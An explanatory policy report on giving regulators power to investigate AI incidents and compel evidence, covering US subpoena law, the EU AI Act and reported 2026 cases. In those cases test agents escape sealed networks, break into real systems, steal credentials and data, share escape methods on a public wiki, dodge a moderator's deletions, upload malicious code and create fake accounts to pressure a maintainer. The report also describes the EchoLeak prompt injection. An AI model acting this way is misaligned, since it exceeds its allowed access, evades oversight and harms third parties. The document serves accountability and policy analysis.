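# Should an AI Regulator Be Able to Investigate Incidents and Compel Evidence from Frontier Developers?

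## What it means to investigate an AI incident and to compel evidence

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, escapes its operators' control or breaches security. When the system is one of the most capable general-purpose models, the frontier developer that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, holds most of the evidence and usually runs the investigation. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reported that frontier developers largely control both the investigation of such incidents and what the public learns about them. Developers admit outside evaluators, independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research that examine models or records, but set the scope, terms and timing of their work. In 2026 several developers' models broke into real computer systems during tests, and members of Congress began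 to propose giving a public body the power to investigate and demand evidence.

The word "incident" has no settled definition. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definition, which covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The definition matters because it determines what an investigator may examine. If an AI system broke into a stranger's server and took nothing, the event might not count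 as an incident under a definition that requires actual harm, even though the same flaw could cause real damage next time.

### Reporting, auditing, investigating, enforcing

An invented case helps to separate four activities that people often confuse. A developer is running hacking exercises to test an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The test network is supposed to be sealed, but an engineer has left an internet connection open. The agent's task is to find a customer database. It finds a real one at a furniture retailer, guesses a weak password and copies 4,000 customer records. An automatic monitor flags the session, but nobody reads the alert for nine days.

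Reporting means telling an authority that an incident happened. The developer might send a three-page report giving the date, the model, what the agent took, and what the company has since changed. The retailer could also send a report. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, distinguish mandatory reports, which the law requires, from voluntary reports and from "citizen" reports by journalists, watchdogs and members of the public. In every case the authority receives only what the reporter knows and decides to include.

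Auditing checks a company's practices against a standard, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An auditor might sample forty test environments and find three that don't block outside connections, without ever mentioning the retailer. In practice, audits and investigations can overlap. The Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, described a draft bill under which private "independent verification organizations" would audit developers with revenues above $500 million. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, would license the auditors. Their audits would aim to identify critical safety incidents, so an audit could be the first to reveal one.

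Someone other than the reporter carries out an incident investigation, working backwards from a single event to produce a timeline, an account of causes and usually some recommendations. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups, which fit the invented case well. System factors lie in how the developer built the agent, such as training that rewarded persistence. Contextual factors lie in the situation, such as the open connection and the weak password. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled its task, such as missing the signs that the retailer was real. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive" without claiming that agents think as people do. An investigator would also want to know why an alert could sit unread for nine days, which concerns the company more than the model.

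Enforcement determines whether someone broke a rule, and it can end in a fine, an order or a lawsuit. A regulator could fine the developer for unauthorised access without learning why the agent targeted the retailer. An investigator could also fully explain the incident and still find that no rule forbade the faulty set-up.

Some agencies do all four. But Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims tend to require conflicting designs. For example, a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report an incident voluntarily.

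### The evidence a developer holds

To explain the break-in at the retailer, an investigator would need at least six kinds of record.

| Evidence | What it contains | What it could settle in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including tool use, with times | When the agent left the sealed network, and by what route |
| Transcripts | Instructions, replies and the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before it acts | Whether the agent's written reasoning mentioned that the target might be real |
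| Saved model versions | The exact model that ran, with notes on what changed since the last version | Whether the agent does the same thing again, and whether an earlier version would have |
| Test configurations | Network settings, permissions, software versions, random seeds | How the connection came to be open |
| Monitoring alerts | Automatic warnings, and the record of who opened them | Why nine days passed |
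| Staff messages | Emails, chats and internal tickets | Whether anyone had raised the open connection before |

Most of the technical entries come from Ezell and colleagues' list of what developers should keep and give investigators on request. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised agent should contain, and would add to that list what the agent wrote to and read from its memory and which tasks it passed to other agents. They focus on attacks on agents, where somebody may have planted a false memory weeks earlier, but they note that the same description could also be used when the agent itself causes the damage.

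Outsiders cannot reconstruct most of this, because it exists only on systems that the developer controls. From its own server logs, the retailer could see that someone came in, from where, and what they copied, but not the instructions, the reasoning or the alert. In 2025, for example, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant leak confidential data. Public advisories described the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could only guess why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or recognised them and obeyed anyway. Investigators would need the logs and the reasoning traces to tell which happened, and they would have to interpret the traces carefully, since a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

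Developers also keep some evidence for only a limited time. In 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Records of a company's own tests may follow other rules. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require logs from systems it classes as high-risk to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker built up in small steps. Johnson reported one case of late discovery, in which OpenAI learned only in August 2026 that its agents had breached an Australian government portal in June.

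### The ladder of compulsory powers

Compulsory powers are legal powers to demand documents, testimony, inspection or access, with a penalty or a court order behind them. They differ a good deal in how much they take out of the company's hands. Running roughly from weakest to strongest, and starting with a request that has no force at all, the ladder looks like this:

1. A voluntary request. The authority asks and the company may say no. When the New York City Council planned a hearing on AI safety for October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath. SpaceXAI had to be pressed, and the council subpoenaed it, according to Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public': NYC Council subpoenas SpaceXAI*.
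2. A reporting duty. The company must tell the authority about an incident, but it writes the account. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill of 2026, would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, as Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office announced in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*.
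3. A preservation duty. The company must keep the evidence unaltered until investigators have examined it. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) covers a bill that would require developers to preserve forensic records as well as to report incidents.
4. A written demand for documents. Now the authority decides what it wants to see. In the United States this often takes the form of a civil investigative demand, a subpoena-like order that an agency issues before any lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over safety incidents, as Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios.
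5. A subpoena for testimony. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce evidence, which a court can enforce. Testimony lets an investigator ask the follow-up question, and ask the engineer as well as the lawyer who drafted the company's reply.
6. Inspection of premises. Investigators enter, look at equipment and copy records themselves, so they no longer depend on the company's own search. For an AI developer the useful "premises" may be an administrator's account, since the logs could be in a rented data centre in another state.
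7. Direct access to a model. Investigators run the model version involved in the incident, under the same conditions, and see what it does. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access or a purpose-built interface, with part or all of the model's internal workings open to view, where an incident is severe enough to justify it.

The order is only rough. A preservation duty gives the authority no evidence by itself, but without one, the logs may be gone by the time the authority demands documents. Model access belongs at the top because it exposes the company's most valuable secret and lets investigators create new evidence by repeating the event with one thing changed. For example, they could run the same agent with instructions that plainly state that the retailer is real.

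Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites Axios's source as saying that each FTC demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said that the agency planned to make top executives testify.

### What happens when a company refuses

A US federal agency with subpoena power can issue a subpoena without a judge's permission, but it needs a judge to enforce one. In the early 2000s, the U.S. Department of Justice described this procedure in a report to Congress that counted about 335 such powers across the executive branch. The report used "administrative subpoena" for any civil demand by an agency for documents or testimony, so it also covers civil investigative demands.

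Suppose an agency demands the test logs from the developer in the invented case. The developer can comply, ask a court to narrow the demand or throw it out, or refuse. If it refuses, the agency cannot seize the logs or, in general, punish the refusal on its own authority. Someone has to go to a federal district court to enforce the demand, and the statute that created the power determines who. Some statutes let the agency apply directly. Others require it to ask the Attorney General, and the local US Attorney's office then reviews the demand and decides whether to take it to court. A few have no enforcement provision, a drafting failure that could recur in a new bill meant to grant "subpoena power".

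After the agency files its petition, the court generally orders the company to explain why the judge should not enforce the subpoena (an order to show cause). The proceeding is summary, and the company gets a full evidentiary hearing only if it first produces facts that suggest it needs one. The judge applies a test from the Supreme Court case *United States v. Powell*: the investigation must have a legitimate purpose, the information must be relevant to that purpose, the agency must not already have it, and the agency must have followed its own procedures. The agency does not have to show probable cause to believe that anyone broke the law, because it may need the documents to find that out. Constitutional rights and legal privilege set further limits. If the company's reasons fall short, the court orders it to comply. The company can appeal that order immediately. It faces sanctions for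 contempt of court only if it still refuses to obey.

The U.S. Department of Justice described the burden of challenging a subpoena as steep, so a developer that fights a well-drafted one will probably lose. But fighting it can delay disclosure, and if the developer keeps logs for only 30 days, the delay may be long enough for them to be deleted, unless the developer already has a duty to preserve them.

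An agency that controls something a company needs can make it expensive to withhold information, without waiting for a judge. The Federal Maritime Commission, for example, told the department that it could suspend a shipping line's tariff for failing to supply information, then impose a penalty of up to $50,000 for each shipment the line carried under the suspended tariff. An agency that can only investigate and recommend depends on the court.

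### Three questions inside one

Whether an AI regulator should be able to investigate incidents and compel evidence is several questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on another.

One question is whether anybody should have the power to investigate incidents and compel evidence from frontier developers, beyond what existing law already gives. A person who thinks companies disclose enough voluntarily need not consider the other questions. The second question is who should hold the power. It could go to an investigation board, which finds causes and recommends changes but does not make rules or punish, or to a regulator, which makes or enforces rules for the industry. The third question is what the evidence may be used for. Under a use restriction, the engineer who left the connection open could explain how it happened, and nobody could use that testimony in a lawsuit or an enforcement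 case. Without a restriction, a careful lawyer might advise the engineer to say as little as possible.

The FTC inquiry shows why it matters to ask separately how an agency will use the evidence it compels. The FTC is asking for records of safety incidents, which an accident investigator would also want. But according to Axios's source, the inquiry concerns possible violations of consumer protection law, and a civil investigative demand gathers evidence ahead of possible litigation. Any explanation the FTC finds for the models' behavior will be a by-product of that work.

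Three positions dominate the debate. The first favors an independent board that can subpoena evidence but conducts no-blame investigations, which aim to prevent a recurrence rather than decide fault. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for such a board in September 2026, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported a cross-party proposal for a review board in November. Under the second position, the regulator would have its own investigators and could act on what they find. The third would leave investigation to the companies and the outside evaluators they admit, with no new compulsory powers. Its supporters can cite a complaint that the federal government is not enforcing the laws it already has, which Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, attributed to Republicans in December.

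## The AI incidents of 2026 and how the facts came out

The invented break-in at the furniture retailer is mild compared with several real ones in 2026, which involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Judging how well disclosure worked requires four dates for each case: when the incident happened, and when the developer, the affected party and the public each learned of it. Those dates are clearest for the break-ins by OpenAI models at Hugging Face and Services Australia, and the facts came out very differently in the two cases.

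### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into some of the live systems behind Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym, and the agents went looking for the answers at Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards for the test but had tried to keep the models off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with its safeguards on, played a smaller part.

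According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took passwords and digital keys for cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging. The report said they also copied some users' private data, part of which ended up in public datasets on the site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets and apps. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

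Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security monitor flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's staff followed this up on 20 July, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its own models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

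The notice came nine days after the first break-in, and publication followed a day later. OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but its monitoring did not flag the break-in while it was going on. Later activity in OpenAI's own network triggered the alert on 19 July, and connecting that activity to the break-in required evidence from both companies.

Nine days is also a generous count, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks:

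- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a monitor raised an alert about agents probing the research network. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

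OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand what the message board meant. The technical report concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI also revised and expanded its public account. In its first post, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the signals from May, June and early July. It described the main model as "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release. The same update added that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) had already reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. According to Fortune, Hugging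 Face published its own 23-page report in late July. OpenAI published its report 36 days after its first disclosure, on the same day as a separate review by METR and Redwood Research.

### The Australian government websites

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model broke into the Medicare statistics site of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reported that the model had been asked only to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. When it could not find the figures, it broke in, ran commands, took internal files and left its own files behind. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

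Services Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI told it. OpenAI had started reviewing old training and test records after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament, found that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

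The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) dates the agency's first request to OpenAI for details to 22 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the flaw nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach to the public on 24 September and called it "obviously unacceptable", according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026).

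OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the breach, by the Australian calendar. Bot Mutiny counted 84 because it started from 18 June, the date of the breach in universal time. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told the agency. The public found out 14 days after the email, a delay largely due to the government. The tabled messages show staffers worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

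OpenAI said it waited 29 days because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The first notice, emailed on 10 September, was still inaccurate. In it, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement of 28 September (quoted at length in Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*) listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no reason to change its passwords.

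The same review found activity at three more Australian bodies, with less serious results. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model obtained system settings and logs. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and survey totals. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible, because that depended on the state's access policies. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents failed to get past access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public.

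OpenAI notified the four bodies on three different dates over two weeks:

| Affected party | Incident | OpenAI learned | OpenAI told the party | Public learned | Incident to notice | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 9 days | Same day |
| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 83 days | At least 29 days |
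| Victorian Department of Health | June | Mid-August | 10 September | By 28 September | 10–14 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | June | Mid-August | 18 September | By 28 September | 11–16 weeks | About 5 weeks |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June | Mid-August | 24 September | By 28 September | 12–17 weeks | About 6 weeks |

Hugging Face had already caught the intruder, announced the break-in and collected evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed quiet for a month. In the Australian cases, OpenAI could choose when to disclose. That may explain the longer delays, but five cases from one company can't establish it, and OpenAI was also working through a huge backlog of records by the time of the Australian cases. Still, longer delays are what one would expect when only the developer knows about an incident.

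Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October, as Bot Mutiny reported in *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). By then, OpenAI had also given notice of a sixth Australian government site.

### Notices to more than 100 organisations

Australia was a small part of what the review found. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, covered a further batch of incidents on 16 September, along with a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. In July, OpenAI had described "a small number of cases" beyond Hugging Face. On 25 September it said it had notified "dozens" of third parties, and on 30 September it said it had notified over 100 organisations as of 26 September.

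According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the company notifies an organisation when a model bypassed the organisation's security controls or affected the availability of its services. It also leans towards notifying when it can't tell whether the data was meant to be public. A notice therefore does not prove a break-in. Some cases involve what OpenAI calls "agent spam", where agents post material on other people's websites that someone then has to clean up. In more serious cases, agents used exposed credentials or injected commands into a site. Some of the affected sites belong to governments and universities.

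The incidents also affected some of OpenAI's own users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), OpenAI said in the 25 September update that its agents had also passed training and evaluation data to outside services, and the company was removing user images that agents had posted to hosting sites.

OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records, working backwards month by month, using about 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI systems narrow down the possible incidents, and human investigators look at each remaining case. After a month OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident, but it expected to send more notices, some of them about events from months earlier.

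Outside researchers found at least one case before OpenAI did. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that in September they discovered OpenAI's agents had been using a German programming wiki to swap information, including ways to escape their test environments. A moderator of the wiki had already started deleting the pages. One agent responded by making a backup copy whose name began with ZZZ, apparently because the moderator was deleting in alphabetical order.

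### Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Meta and Google

Other developers soon reported incidents of their own. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that Anthropic announced it had found similar break-ins after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September, the first nine days after OpenAI's post. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but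 it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

In a separate incident, the same model, Claude Mythos 5, was being tested by a different organization, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models. The institute ran the test in July with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario to study the behavior and published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic published its own assessment that month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

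Unusually, the institute had run the test itself, so it had first-hand evidence of what the Anthropic model did and could publish findings without depending on Anthropic to report the event. But it was also investigating a failure in its own test, so it had a stake in the findings.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN (2026) covered Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and the Indian Express (2026) covered Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. With these two, four leading US developers had acknowledged break-ins within about two months of OpenAI's first post.

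### Who supplied the facts

Almost everything known about what happened inside a developer's network comes from the developer alone. That includes the warning signs OpenAI missed before July, which models were involved, and how the test environments failed. It also includes some of the most reassuring findings, such as OpenAI's statement that no patient records left Australia's systems and Anthropic's statement that its models did not try to conceal anything. Anthropic also said at the Australian hearing that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. That finding may well be right, but an outsider would need the transcripts to check it.

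Victims and governments supplied other facts. Hugging Face established that the break-in had happened and provided evidence that helped identify its source. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its own system. The tabled documents gave the times of the emails and showed how slowly the news moved through the Australian government. OpenAI had no way of knowing about that delay, and the government had little reason to publicize it. Officials conducting inquiries in several countries have since begun asking for more information.

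Some basic facts are still missing from the public record. OpenAI anonymised its published summaries of the activity behind its notices, so outsiders can't ask most of the affected organisations what they found on their own systems. Its technical report refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1". OpenAI has explained why it waited to write to Services Australia, but that explanation doesn't cover why it used a public tip-off inbox to report a breach of a government system. The state of Victoria, not OpenAI, can say whether the agents accessed health data that the public may not see.

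The developers deserve credit for what they published. OpenAI's technical report includes details that embarrass the company, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test run continue, which no victim could have forced it to disclose. In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported a breach that the agency had missed for almost three months and might never have found. It is also paying for a search that mostly produces bad news about itself. Anthropic published a critical assessment of its own models. The companies disclosed most of this before any authority had compelled them to, though by August the press, the industry and the victims were all watching.

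### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

The public could learn of these incidents only if someone noticed them and disclosed them. Services Australia did not notice the Medicare breach, which came to light because Hugging Face had noticed its own incident and that case prompted OpenAI to review its old records. Without Hugging Face's detection, the June break-in might still be undiscovered among the 50 petabytes. Researchers were able to find the German wiki because the agents had written on public pages. An agent that only reads a private file leaves nothing for outsiders to find.

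For the same reason, the number of disclosures is a poor way to compare companies. OpenAI's figure of over 100 counts organisations notified after a very large search, including doubtful cases, while Anthropic's figure of four counts incidents. A developer with few disclosures may have better-contained models, may have searched less, or may define incidents more narrowly. The cluster of disclosures after July also doesn't establish that such events were new in 2026, since it partly reflects when the companies started looking.

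The delays in the table are also biased, probably downwards, because the table can only include incidents that a developer has already disclosed. If a company found a break-in in August and has still told nobody, that delay is already longer than any in the table but is missing from it.

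## What authorities can already demand from frontier developers

Several authorities can already force a frontier developer to hand over evidence, and in the autumn of 2026 some began doing so. The European Commission has the widest powers, which extend to a model's inner workings, but it could not fine developers until 2 August, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the United States, the FTC has turned to consumer protection law, and new state AI laws require companies to report some incidents. The UK has relied mainly on developers' consent.

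### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. Companies have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

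The European Commission's most basic power is to request information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can ask for the documentation that developers must keep and anything else it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A company's lawyers may write the reply, but the company is responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

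*Article 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also lets the Commission evaluate the model if the information from an earlier request was not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

A separate regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets out how much access this can involve. It has been in force since 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Evaluators may get access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that host the model. They may inspect and change the state of the system while it runs, and their access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the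 developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot see how they are testing its model.

This power ranks highest among those described earlier, but the Commission lacks some of the lower-ranked ones. Articles 91 to 93 do not let it summon witnesses or search offices, although the EU's Digital Services Act does let it inspect the premises of very large online platforms. In the invented case of the furniture retailer, the Commission might be able to rerun the agent, but it could not compel the engineer who left the connection open to answer questions.

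*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 101* sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules, withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for withholding logs alone.

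The Commission can impose the fine itself, unlike a US agency, which generally has to ask a judge to enforce its subpoena. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and its investigative steps restart that period.

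### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents. They must report relevant information "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The Act does not say how many days that allows. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance, sets deadlines for the initial report:

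- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Until the incident is resolved, the developer should send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. Most of the relevant developers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, though Meta declined in July 2025. The binding duty is the vaguer one in Article 55, so a company that misses one of these deadlines does not automatically break the law, but it loses an easy way to show that it complied.

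OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not report it to Services Australia for another 29 days. If the victim had been a European agency and the event had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's deadlines would have required an initial report by about 17 August. But that report would have gone to the AI Office, and the code does not require the developer to tell the victim.

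The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so it would not have shortened the time before OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. A developer with poor monitoring also has longer to report after an incident than one that notices quickly.

The Act also leaves unclear which break-ins count as serious incidents. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An agent that only copies passwords may cause none of the physical harms. The Hugging Face incident might qualify under the last category, because the agents copied users' private data and the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. A break-in that exposed only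 system settings would be harder to classify as a serious incident.

### How the Commission has used these powers

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice". The Commission says it may use formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

The Commission used those powers within weeks of getting them. In late August, it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, asking about safety, security and how they train their models, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The AI Office has few people to read that many replies. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, put the number of staff working on AI safety at 40.

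In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

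On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

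The implementing regulation lets the Commission request information and evaluate models before it opens proceedings, so opening them would give it little new access to evidence. Even at that stage, it can keep a model off the market in an emergency. Proceedings are the formal route to a fine, and they end with one or with a decision to close the case. The regulation also restricts disclosure of business secrets in the file. The public might therefore learn whether OpenAI broke a rule and still not get a full account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face.

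### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

The Commission may have trouble using these powers on the incidents that prompted the inquiry, because those incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The comparison in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this year's revision of the Act kept this wording. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research before they reach the market.

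Constantin reported that some lawyers argue these provisions put internal testing outside the AI Office's authority. Their argument applies to much of the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's unreleased research model might not count as a general-purpose AI model under a literal reading of the Act.

But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on the market, so tests on GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fall outside it if OpenAI had already released the model in the EU by July. The Commission's position would therefore depend partly on the release date and on how much each model did, which should be in the developer's logs.

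Some of the Act's wording also suggests that it covers development. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Recital 115 likewise describes reporting when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Recitals help to interpret a law but are not binding on their own, and a developer could reply that both passages concern only models it later sells. Still, it would be odd for the Act to require companies to manage the risks of development but not to cover incidents that happen during it.

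Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data about it. Although the agents reached the real world, their escape from a supposedly sealed network does not fit that definition well.

Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported another theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This looks like the Commission's most promising route, at least where a developer already has models on the EU market. Leaks from its test networks may show that it is also failing to manage the risks of its products properly. No court has ruled on the point.

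Whether the Act covers a test affects the Commission's access to evidence as well as its power to impose fines. An ordinary information request has to be necessary for assessing compliance with the Act, so if the Act does not cover a test, the developer can argue that the Commission has no right to the test's logs. Both companies have replied to the requests, so the Commission may get what it needs without settling the question.

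### California and New York

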